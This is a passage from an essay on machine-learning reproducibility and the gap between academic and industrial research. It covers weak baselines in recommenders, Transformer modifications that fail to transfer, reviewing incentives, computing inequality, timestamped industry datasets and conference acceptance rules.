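No optimizer kept its rank across the tasks. Soap came first on molecules but fifth on news sentences, where it did worse than AdamW. A paper that tests a new optimizer on only one task can therefore report a real gain that most readers will not see on their own tasks.

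### Recommenders with weak rivals

The same problem affects a field much closer to the online shop. Intent-aware recommenders are designed to infer what a shopper wants to do, such as compare options or buy a present, and most recent ones use elaborate neural networks. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) selected 13 recent papers from leading conferences and journals and got the code for five of them to run. They compared those five models with older, simpler methods, trying 35 to 50 combinations of settings for each simple method that had settings to tune.

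One of the simple methods, ItemKNN, recommends products similar to those a user already chose. It treats two products as similar if the same people tend to choose both. Another, RP³β, takes short random walks from a user to the products they chose, then to other users of those products, then to other products those users chose, and corrects for popularity.

Each of the five neural models was less accurate than at least one simple method. On Gowalla, a record of places people visited, the simple method RP³β put 24.5% of the relevant places in its top 20, while BIGCF, the newest of the five models, put 20.6% there. BIGCF's inventors had compared it with 15 other methods, so a long list of baselines doesn't guarantee that a new method beats the simple ones. Most of the five papers also used one fixed embedding size, the number of values that describe each user or product, for all methods, in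 one case "for a fair comparison". As with weight decay, a shared value can make the baselines less accurate than they could be. Weak baseline results also spread from paper to paper, as most of the baseline scores in the BIGCF paper are the same as those in an earlier one.

Shehzad and colleagues introduced a smaller imbalance of their own by tuning the simple methods for every dataset but mostly running the neural models with the settings that came with the code. One neural model, DGCF, scored 13.3% on Gowalla with those settings and 17.3% with another team's. This doesn't overturn the result, because RP³β scored 18.3% on the same data, slightly more than the 17.9% in the original DGCF paper.

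The study is too harsh on another model, IDS4NR, which was designed to make less obvious recommendations as well as accurate ones. The study concludes that the simple methods also beat IDS4NR on a score that combines accuracy, variety and novelty. But on the MovieLens film ratings, its own figures show IDS4NR scoring 0.454 and the best simple method 0.217.

*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) surveyed 51 papers from the reproducibility track of the field's main conference and found that they rely on the same few datasets and metrics as other research. A simple method that outperforms complex ones on MovieLens and Amazon books might still lose to them on a furniture shop's data.

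### Many modifications, few survivors

The best-of-many problem also affects a whole field when many teams each try a different idea and publish only what seems to work. Researchers have proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase, starting from a model with 223 million weights, and found that most did not meaningfully improve it.

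Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase the team used. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise using 19 mostly newer modifications and a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 language tests varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between.

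Even the six high scores need caution. If all 19 changes were useless and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues required each result to pass a test 19 times as strict. Two modifications passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization steps, gained 0.7. But training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

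The evidence for Softpick is also weaker than it looks, because three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives p = 0.0053. A Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons raises this to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

But a strict test also hides small but real improvements. At 3 billion weights, all seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The baseline ran only once at that size, so an unlucky run would make all seven look better than they are. It would have to be very unlucky, though, since 0.9 points is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size. The conclusion in the paper's title may therefore be too pessimistic.

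Both Transformer studies kept the training settings fixed, which Wen and colleagues criticize in research on optimizers. Testing this way makes sense for someone who wants a change that works without further tuning, but it can't show that a modification would still fail after tuning. Narang's team tried 25 configurations of one failed design. Only two improved on its first result, and none matched the baseline.

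### Additions that get in each other's way

Techniques that work separately can also fail when combined. Between January and October 2025, researchers published nine recipes for using reinforcement learning to train small language models to solve mathematics problems. Each recipe combined at least two special techniques, such as several training stages or a penalty for long answers. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used a single stage with fixed settings and one common technique for keeping training stable.

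On one model with 1.5 billion weights, the simple recipe averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 53.1% for a recipe with nine stages. On another model of the same size, it averaged 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a recipe that gave the model partial solutions as hints. It used about half as much computing as the other recipes, assuming that they discarded half of their generated answers. These results show that the models could do as well without the extra stages or hints, but the leads are too small to show that the additions did harm. Plain replay did similarly well against elaborate continual-learning methods.

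He and colleagues then added two common techniques to their own recipe. A penalty for overlong answers lowered accuracy on a 2024 competition from 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. The second drop is surprising because the new checker was meant to accept correct answers that the original sometimes rejected. In both cases the model tried a much narrower range of solutions during training.

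The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so each five-point drop amounts to one and a half problems. The team also didn't retune the recipe after making the additions. The length penalty had worked in its original recipe, so the experiment mainly shows that a technique's value depends on the rest of the recipe.

### When the gain is smaller than the uncertainty

A gain can be real and fairly measured and still not matter in use. The statistician David Hand argued this about classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). His argument starts with diminishing returns, because simple methods find the large, obvious patterns in the data and leave only small ones for elaborate methods.

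Hand took ten datasets at random and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight boundaries. The starting point was a rule that puts every case in the most common class:

share achieved = (error of the rule − error of the linear method) / (error of the rule − best published error)

On a diabetes dataset, the baseline error rate was 35.0%. The linear method reduced it to 22.1% and the best published method to 19.8%, so the linear method achieved 85% of the best method's improvement, the lowest share among the ten datasets. The best published error rates were also the lowest from many attempts on the same public data, so part of their advantage over the linear method was probably luck.

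Two methods can achieve similar shares of the improvement but have very different error rates, as a colleague pointed out to Hand. On a dataset of image segments, the linear method achieved 91% of the improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, almost six times the best method's 1.4%.

Hand also argues that drift can reduce the advantage of a more complicated model. He trained a linear model and a more complicated decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank, and tested both on later customers. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could only have started using either model shortly before then, because it had to wait two years to learn which of the first customers had repaid, so it would have missed most of the period when the tree did better.

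Other uncertainties, such as wrong labels and changes in how a class is defined, have a similar effect. For example, a bank may start counting customers as defaulters after four months of missed payments instead of three. Fitting the old definition very precisely then has little benefit.

Several statisticians replied in the same journal. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that people often oversell new methods but denied that this rules out important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer more examples of complex models failing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supplied more evidence for simple rules but described a way to compare classifiers without knowing how serious each kind of mistake is, which removes one of Hand's uncertainties.

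Stine's complaint is fair, since the drift argument relies largely on data from one bank. Later evidence also goes against linear models. On TabReD, which tests models on data from after the training period, a linear model ranked far behind boosted trees. Hand's argument is more convincing as a warning about small differences, such as the 0.3% between optimizers on the molecule task, which drift or a slightly different metric could easily outweigh.

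### What a component costs to keep

A component that slows training affects a researcher once, but a company at every retraining. Shehzad's team timed training on a dataset with 1.7 million interactions. ItemKNN took 141 seconds. KGIN, one of the five neural models, took 117,360 seconds, or almost 33 hours, and was less accurate. A shop with the same hardware could not retrain KGIN every night.

Under the earlier formula for the best retraining interval, √(2R/a), a model that costs more to train should be retrained less often. KGIN takes about 834 times as long to train as ItemKNN. If computing were the only cost of retraining and every second cost the same, KGIN's best interval would be √834, or about 29, times as long. A shop that should retrain ItemKNN daily should then retrain KGIN about once a month, and its average daily cost of retraining and staleness combined would also be about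 29 times as high.

A method can be much slower than its count of arithmetic operations suggests. On the image task, Bolatov and colleagues found that Soap needed only 0.3% more arithmetic per training step than AdamW but took 190% longer, because it performs many small operations that GPUs run inefficiently.

Each component also adds settings to tune. Wen's team searched eight settings for AdamW alone. Trying every combination of three values for each would take 3⁸ = 6,561 runs, and a ninth setting would triple that number. The settings may need to be tuned again when the model grows, since Xin found that the best combination of learning rate and weight decay changed with model size. Complexity is a further problem for companies that must be able to explain their decisions, which Hand notes is sometimes a legal requirement in credit scoring.

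These costs explain why a company may ignore an improvement it believes is real. A reader commenting in 2012 on Braun, in *Academia vs. Industry*, likewise argued that the cost of new methods keeps industry from adopting marginal gains. Suppose a component raises sales by 0.1% and the profit margin is 10%. A shop with $10 million in yearly sales earns an extra $1,000 a year, which pays for perhaps two days of an engineer's time. A platform with $10 billion in sales earns an extra $1 million and can afford someone to maintain the component.

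### When complexity pays

Scale is one good reason to accept a complicated method. If a speed-up of 1.1 times held for a $200 million training run, it would save about $18 million. That figure counts only the data needed, and slower training steps could cancel much of the saving. Wen's team predicts from its smaller runs that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. Yet Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, and Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Their choice is a reason to doubt predictions from small models, though it doesn't show how much either company gained.

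Some additions are valuable because they help almost everywhere. In Narang's study, SwiGLU improved pretraining, later training on specific tasks, and translation, without slowing the model down. In an ordinary Transformer layer, a simple function decides which signals pass through. SwiGLU calculates two sets of values from the same input and uses one to scale the other:

output = F₁(x) × swish(F₂(x))

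F₁ and F₂ are learned weighted sums, and swish is a smooth function that shrinks most negative values to near zero. By 2026, SwiGLU was common enough that Zhao and colleagues used it in their baseline.

Mixture-of-experts layers have lasted as well, although they are a much bigger change. They replace one large block of the network with many blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Their later use in very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, suggests that they didn't do well in the 2021 study just because the idea came from the same codebase.

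Other gains depend on the task. Muon's score on news sentences was almost 10% better than that of a carefully tuned AdamW, far more than chance would explain. The training runs were only 3% as long as those in the original papers, so the lead might shrink with longer training. Shehzad's team cites another reproduction in which some complex graph-based recommenders beat well-tuned simple ones. A company can run the comparison on its own data to find out whether its task is one where the complex method helps.

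Complexity is also easier to justify when it requires few extra resources, like the second training objective in Google's click model, or when it solves a problem the simple method demonstrably has. He and colleagues accept that extra techniques may help when computing is very scarce, rewards are noisy, or training fails in ways their own runs did not.

Small gains in accuracy are worth more when the data change slowly. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agrees with Friedman that reading handwritten zip codes is such a case, because people's handwriting probably changes slowly. If a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, half as many letters go to the wrong place, and the post office can expect much the same benefit next year.

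## Why academic and industrial researchers choose different problems

Academic researchers need accepted papers to get jobs, grants and promotions, so it can make sense for them to publish a 0.1% gain that a company could sensibly ignore. Companies and universities also have different data, computers and users, so some questions are practical for only one of them to study.

### What reviewers reward

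Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large conferences, where a few volunteers review each paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, note that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat acceptance at ICLR, one of these conferences, as evidence that a paper is good. The number of papers under review there grew eightfold between 2023 and 2027, and more of them now score near the cutoff. In simulations fitted to the real ratings, the share of papers rejected among those a much larger panel would have put in the top tenth rose from one in eight in 2023 to one in four in 2027. These odds make a higher score on a well-known benchmark attractive to researchers, because a hurried reviewer can grasp it quickly.

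Reviewers also want novelty. ICLR asked them to rate it separately in 2022 and 2023, and *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) reports that the conference rejected essentially every sampled paper that reviewers agreed had low novelty. Low novelty may not have caused the rejections, since weak papers tend to be both unoriginal and poorly done. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 28,000 ICLR submissions, papers with clear writing and prompt, substantive replies to reviewers were accepted more often.

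*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 language-technology researchers, about 70% of them academics, conducted between November 2022 and May 2023. Senior participants remembered a small field in which funders were content with an impressive demonstration. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then began to demand yearly scores. One participant said the typical paper now has to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table", meaning the best score.

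Other participants defended benchmarks, saying they helped people exchange ideas and abandon elegant methods that performed badly. Nearly all found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still considered them necessary. The participants were mostly established researchers at Western institutions, so the interviews are better evidence of how the incentives work than of how common each view is.

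There is less direct evidence on how reviewers treat simple methods. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for the main language-technology conferences, lists "This method is too simple" among the common problems in reviews, and its guidelines advise reviewers that simpler solutions are preferable because they are less brittle and easier to deploy. *LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted 500 passages from 2022 reviews, most of them poorly justified criticisms, into types. Demands for extra experiments were the most common, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. "Too simple" was one of the rarer types. The team chose passages that looked like bad criticism, so these results don't show how often papers are rejected because their methods are simple. Measuring that would take an experiment in which reviewers judge the same result from a simple and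 a complicated method, and nobody appears to have published one.

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analyzed 124,615 ICLR reviews to measure a related effect, the reward for elaborate wording. In 2018, an abstract with one standard deviation more long, non-technical words was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the figure was −0.015. When a language model rated papers from all the years with the same prompt, its ratings continued to favor such words, by about 0.08, so changes in the papers probably don't explain the shift. Zheng attributes it to reviewers no longer trusting elaborate prose once AI made it easy to produce. Coding agents are making elaborate methods easier to produce too, and reviewers may come to discount those, although a needless component is harder to spot than a long word.

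### The data anyone can download

Industry interviewees often objected to the tasks themselves. One said that "most of the academic benchmarks out there are not real tasks". Researchers can only study tasks they can get data for, and they tend to choose the same few datasets.

*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) cites reviews that found MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, in 40% to 84% of the recommender papers they covered. One popular version has 6,040 users and 3,706 films, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems* (2024), while Taobao has half a billion users. *FINALLY* (2026) reports that only eight of the 58 full papers at the field's main conference in 2024 explained why their datasets suited the experiment. Researchers in other fields also favor a few popular datasets. In every field *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of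 the papers using public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets.

Academic researchers have good reasons to use familiar datasets, which allow comparison with earlier work and are already known to reviewers. But *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an argument that a dominant benchmark favors methods that happen to fit its peculiarities. It also notes that researchers often use datasets made for some other purpose.

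Researchers with access to private data may still use open datasets. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) found that 78.3% of the machine-learning papers it examined from researchers at Facebook, Google and Microsoft relied on them. These researchers also want others to be able to check and build on their results.

The available data are especially unhelpful for research on keeping models current. A study of when to retrain needs the time of each record, the date its label arrived and ideally a history of past releases, but Rubachev and colleagues found that even timestamps are often missing. CIFAR-100 is free and easy to use, which probably explains the standard continual-learning experiment better than any belief among researchers that companies have lost their old data.

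### Four GPUs and no users

In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to the summary in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, but a much larger study found a similar result. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Accepted papers that reported their hardware used a median of four GPUs.

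Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments that they left out of the paper. Developing a paper's results may therefore have taken more GPUs than reproducing them appears to require.

Some problems can't be studied with four GPUs. The large pretraining run estimated earlier at 69 million GPU-hours would take them almost 2,000 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's AI institute, lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities produced one, and five were collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI compiled the list and selects models partly for advancing the state of the art, which favors organizations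 that can afford large training runs. Universities still publish far more papers. Of those that Hao and colleagues examined, 4,851 had senior authors from academia and 1,425 had senior authors from industry.

More computing is associated with more citations. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one with the GPUs' total speed. Well-funded groups may also have better-known researchers, which could explain part of the link. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues that hardware does not guarantee influence in language technology.

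Most continual-learning papers limit storage but not computing, even though academics are short of computing power. Extra training on CIFAR-100 is inexpensive even for a university, so researchers can ignore what is the main cost for a company.

A university group can rent a bigger computer for a month, but it can't rent a shop's customers. Suppose a shop has a click rate p and wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level. A common rule of thumb gives the number of page views needed in each half of an A/B test:

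n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

To detect a rise from 5% to 5.05%, the shop needs about 3 million views per group. A researcher with 1,000 volunteers who each see one page could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 9%. Few real improvements are that large, so academics use recorded clicks instead, which are biased towards the old system.

Grants could narrow some of these gaps, but they also influence what researchers study. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation awarded about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 with the same total funding, and that the success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%. They warn that when promotion depends on grants, researchers may choose fundable problems over those they consider most important.

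### Trials that companies don't publish

Companies have the missing evidence but seldom release it. Customer records are private and commercially valuable. Stanford HAI also found that developers had not released training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. One academic in the interviews said research had become more open and reproducible "except for those tech companies who share nothing".

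Unpublished failures may be the greater loss. Google's engineers published some of the techniques they had rejected for their click model, but companies usually have little reason to spare competitors from testing bad ideas. An academic who reads only about successful releases can't tell whether nobody has tried a method or several companies have dropped it without reporting it. Universities also leave failures unreported. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to reject negative results merely for being negative, because the bias against them contributes to hype.

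### Ideas as the unit of progress

The May 2026 paper that described the "complexity premium" proposes a different standard for judging research. In *Position*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Toronto argues that reviewers should value an idea for what it predicts about real models, and not for a leaderboard gain or an impressive theorem. The proposal has three parts:

- An idea is a claim about how or why a system behaves, with stated limits.
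- A signature is a measurable pattern that should appear in modern models if the idea is right.
- A tailored experiment looks for that pattern, and includes a case in which it should be absent.

The paper discusses mixup as an example, a technique that trains a model on blends of two training examples. This is meant to make the model behave almost linearly between them. If it does, the model's output should change at a steady rate as a picture shifts from all cat to all dog. A researcher can measure this directly on real photographs, regardless of the accuracy score.

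Small groups can often afford such experiments. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers not to demand larger models unless the claim is about large models. The paper considers the objection that researchers could unconsciously design a targeted test to confirm a favorite theory, whereas a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that clear predictions and control cases can make targeted tests just as rigorous. Another objection is that governments should address unequal resources through funding, without changing what counts as good evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that standards that routinely exclude people also make the science worse.

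The approach suits questions about causes. For example, Ash and Adams's explanation of why warm starts can do harm predicts that old images will move the weights more after shrinking, and anyone with one GPU can check this. But a shop deciding whether to use shrink and perturb also needs to know how much accuracy it would gain and what the method would cost, which still requires a realistic comparison with a well-tuned baseline. The paper also doesn't test whether reviewers who followed its advice would choose better work.

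### Whether research should serve industry

Raffel wrote *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* in August 2026 for students who had come to him in despair after people in industry told them academic work was useless. He accepts much of the factual complaint. Some methods help only at small scale, and many fail when someone else implements them, as in the Transformer study he co-wrote. But most practitioners also work at small scale, and matching an expensive system at lower cost is an achievement in itself. Small budgets can also force people to invent methods that later turn out to scale.

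Raffel's deeper objection is to measuring research by its use to companies. When his group began working on community-built models, a former colleague at Google called the work especially fitting for a university because large companies would not do it. Raffel now also studies the risks of AI, and he says this work often runs against industry's interests. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) argues that as professors and students leave for the laboratories, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the laboratories build, and gives this as a related reason to keep such work independent.

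Others have taken the opposite position to Raffel's, though nobody appears to have published a direct reply. *Industrial Illusions* (Prochaska, 2026) describes a keynote by Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind to researchers who study how people work with computers. As Prochaska summarizes it, Morris urged them to adapt to a future led by frontier laboratories or be left behind. Prochaska found many of the topics Morris suggested worthwhile but objected to the implication that scholars who ignore the companies' agenda will become irrelevant.

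Raffel is right that researchers can choose other goals. The argument about small scale is strong, but it doesn't justify unrealistic tests. A small company still has labels that arrive late and customers whose tastes change, so a random split can mislead it just as it misleads Google. It also has fewer engineers to retune a method that fails in a new setting, so fragile methods do the most harm to the people Raffel has in mind. He says himself that this fragility is nothing to be proud of, and he wants authors to test on many models, applications and codebases.

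The defense doesn't cover a paper that claims to lower the cost of updating models but never measures computing. Unsupported claims of benefit seem to be common. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that, of 100 annotated machine-learning papers, 71% mentioned no societal need, 16% named one without justifying the connection, and only 3% justified it rigorously. *Dead Zone of Accountability* argues that even purely theoretical papers can make implicit claims about society, and that researchers should state these claims openly. That is a lot to ask of a theorist, but it is reasonable to ask of a researcher whose introduction mentions companies' retraining costs.

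### Companies as judges of research

If companies decided which research was worthwhile, they would also make mistakes, such as judging ideas too soon. Some interview participants blamed the long neglect of neural networks, until about 2011, on funders who wanted ideas to score well immediately. A company that needs results this year has the same reason to pass over a method that would take ten years to produce them.

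Companies can also stay with a scientific problem for years, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That work won a Nobel Prize. Yet most of the original authors have moved to other projects in the past year, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article relaying *Financial Times* reporting. Some now work on research agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Google responded that its science team had widened its work without changing direction. Reassigning people after a success doesn't prove impatience, but university researchers can usually decide for themselves whether to stay with a problem.

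Secrecy makes a company's claims about a method hard to check. If an engineer tells one of Raffel's students that a method doesn't work at scale, the student can't see how carefully the company tuned it or whether a bug caused the failure. Companies also have an interest in the outcome. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems are often the ones who build them and profit from their use.

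Companies may also overlook academic work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry researchers favor citing industry papers more strongly than academic researchers favor citing academic ones. This may be partly because industry produces many papers that need a lot of computing, and such papers cite academic work less.

Existing systems also bias companies against methods that are hard to integrate. Suppose a new method would save a company $50,000 a year but cost $200,000 in engineering time to fit into its current software. A company that expects to replace the system in three years should turn it down. The same method could be the better choice from the first day for a new company with no software to adapt.

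## Measures that would bring research and practice closer

Most remedies for the gap require work that earns little credit, so it matters who would have to do it and what they would have to give up. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) is a well-known call for change. Kiri Wagstaff, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, checked 152 papers from the 2011 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from a popular public archive. Only one included an interpretation of its results in terms of the field the data came from.

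Wagstaff also objected to judging every task by the same metrics. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for telling iris species apart, but deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. Conferences also rewarded only the middle of a project, giving researchers little credit for finding a problem and collecting the data, or for persuading anyone to use the result.

To redirect the field, Wagstaff proposed six Impact Challenges:

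- a law or legal decision that relies on a machine-learning analysis
- $100 million saved through better decisions
- a conflict between nations averted by good translation
- a 50% cut in cybersecurity break-ins
- a human life saved by a recommended diagnosis or treatment
- a 10% rise in one country's Human Development Index

Nobody appears to have tracked whether the challenges were met. Some were within reach, since Lyft's matching system alone reportedly adds more than $30 million a year in revenue, though revenue is not the same as savings. Others are almost impossible to verify. It would be hard to show that a translation program prevented a war, or that machine learning caused a tenth of a country's development. The list is useful as a reminder of what research is for, but reviewers can't use it to judge a paper.

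The early replies disagreed about how bad things were. Braun (2012), in *Is Machine Learning Losing Impact?*, summarized the complaint as a lack of sharing, since people probably do solve real problems with machine learning but seldom tell researchers about it. A post on *Open Thoughts*, MLOSS's blog about open-source machine-learning software, replied that people stop noticing successful technology. It suggested, half in jest, measuring the field's impact by the decline of its conferences, which have since grown enormously.

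A journal used some of Wagstaff's ideas in its review rules for a special issue, *Machine Learning for Science and Society*. Papers did not need a new technique if they applied an old one in a new way, and they were expected to include evidence from experts in the field concerned.

Twelve years after the original paper, Wagstaff and a group of medical researchers revisited the problem in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) and found that many of the criticisms still held. For example, researchers had published several hundred models for COVID-19, but only a handful were promising enough for hospitals to use. One of the group's new challenges is to keep a model current. A hospital would run a model that predicts when patients will get worse, and after ten years the model should retain at least 95% of its original accuracy and effect on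 deaths for every demographic group. The hospital could check this from its own records. But ten years is longer than a doctorate or most grants, so the later years would need separate funding.

### Stating the constraint and the budget

Authors could start by stating who has the problem they are solving. In a continual-learning paper, the example might be a clinic that must delete scans after 30 days, or a robot with 8 GB of storage. The paper would then give each method's GPU-hours for tuning and for the final runs. Reporting these takes little effort because training software can record the hours automatically.

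Some venues already ask for part of this. The 2023 *Reproducibility Criteria* of ALTA, a language-technology workshop, include computing equipment, average running time or energy use, and number of parameters. *ACM TORS Raises the Bar* describes a recommender-research journal's new criteria for reproducibility and fair comparison.

Voluntary reporting rules are not enough, however. Said and Bellogín examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the main recommender conference, and found that 29 did not report how the data was split. Among the rest, a random split was the most common choice. If researchers who specialize in checking other people's work leave this out, a voluntary rule will not get everyone else to report it. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals* (2026) adds that a checklist does not guarantee that anyone independent has run the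 experiments.

Reporting also doesn't correct unequal tuning. If a paper discloses that its own method received far more tuning than the baseline, reviewers still have to reject the conclusion or ask for a weaker claim.

### Releasing data from real systems

Only companies can supply timestamped records on a large scale, and several have recently done so.

Yandex's *Yambda-5B* contains 4.79 billion listens, likes and dislikes, collected over ten months from a million users of the company's music service. Timestamps are in five-second steps. A flag shows whether the listener found a track alone or through a recommendation, so researchers can separate what people wanted from what the recommender in use at the time showed them. A smaller version with 50 million events suits a university computer. The dataset's page showed 9,188 downloads in one month, which suggests demand for it.

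Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *VK-LSVD*, describe an even larger release from the Russian social network VK, with 40 billion views of short videos by 10 million users over six months. The release splits the data by time into 25 weeks for training, one for validation and one for testing.

They compared the time-based split with a random one on a small sample, using a score that rewards placing relevant videos near the top of a list of 20. Recommending the most popular videos scored 0.0024 with the time-based split and 0.0218 with the random one, nine times as much. A standard method called iALS scored 0.0262 and 0.0655. The methods ranked in the same order on both splits, but iALS's score fell from eleven times that of plain popularity with the time-based split to three times with the random one. Presumably the training data in the random split included signs of which videos were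 about to become popular.

Shops have also released data. *The Synerise Dataset* presents e-commerce records used in the 2025 RecSys competition. *When History Misleads* (2026) tests a recommender on KuaiSearch, a dataset of shopping searches on the video platform Kuaishou that includes both clicks and purchases. The paper uses a subset covering about 102,000 users over one month.

Even these releases leave out much of what a study of retraining needs. VK's files give the week and the order of events, but the published list of fields has no clock time, so a researcher can replay weekly updates but not precise daily ones. VK also combines all of a user's views of a video into one row, which has the date of the first view and the total watch time. A row from March can therefore leak information about watching that happened in May. Neither the VK nor the Yandex release describes when the company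 replaced its own models. A shop's data would also have to cover more than a year to show whether last December helps to predict this one.

Privacy limits what companies can add. VK replaced all names with numbers and left out the videos, so nobody can use the data to test models that take video as input. It included each user's age, gender and location. With ages from 18 to 70, two genders and 80 locations, there are 53 × 2 × 80 = 8,480 possible groups, with an average of about 1,200 users each. Combined with a long viewing history, these details could identify someone, although an attacker would first have to work out which video each number refers to.

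Balagopalan and colleagues think such fears are often overblown. They point to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records first released in 1996. One version alone has more than 5,500 citations, and nobody is known to have identified a patient from the collection. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who identified a patient would have little reason to announce it.

Some companies release artificial data instead. T-ECD, another Russian dataset, has 135 billion synthetic shopping records. Poslavsky and colleagues object that using synthetic records limits the dataset's use for real problems. The objection is especially strong for research on drift, because the tastes of artificial customers change only in ways that somebody programmed.

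### Software that can stop and resume

An academic experiment usually runs all its tasks in one session, whereas a company might update its model every week, perhaps on a different machine each time. *Renate* (Wistuba, Ferianc and colleagues, 2023) presents an Amazon software library built for such repeated updates. After each update, Renate saves the model and everything the method needs for the next one, such as its stored examples. It reads old examples from disk, so the replay memory can be larger than the computer's RAM. It can also search for new settings at every update.

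Wistuba and colleagues' test of the library shows why the last feature matters. They repeated a published CIFAR-10 comparison between plain replay and Dark Experience Replay (DER), a more elaborate version. DER was clearly better with the published settings, but its advantage disappeared when they changed only the order in which the classes arrived. Retuning at each update reduced the problem. A company can't choose the order in which its data arrive or tune on future data, so the original result would have been a poor guide.

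Renate did not catch on, as far as public figures show. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded 62 downloads in a month and one change by the developers in a year. piwheels' *Renate* page dates the latest version to July 2, 2024. That version and the one before it only fixed security problems in packages that Renate relies on. Renate's requirements exclude PyTorch 2, which came out in 2023. Avalanche, a library for research experiments, had 1,939 stars on GitHub, compared with 297 for Renate.

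Download counts miss copies inside companies, so Amazon's own teams may have used it more than the public did. Still, the library's fate suggests that software was not the main obstacle. A company that retrains on a schedule already saves its models and data, and can implement uniform replay in a few lines of code. Researchers could adopt the idea without the library by stopping their program after every update and starting the next from saved files. This would take a few hours' work, and any method that depends on something left in memory would fail before publication.

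### What venues accept

Conference organizers can change what researchers do quickly, because authors read the submission rules. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest conferences, now asks authors to choose a contribution type. The types include negative results and work that meets the needs of a specific application. Negative results must meet a high standard of significance and originality.

The *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) require that convincing evidence support a paper's claims and that some readers be interested in it. A method does not have to beat the best existing score, and authors whose evidence falls short may reduce their claims instead of running more experiments. TMLR also gives a special certificate to reproductions, and awarded 22 in 2024, up from 8 in 2023. Papers published in TMLR can now also appear at big conferences,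 and NeurIPS is featuring 64 of them in December 2026.

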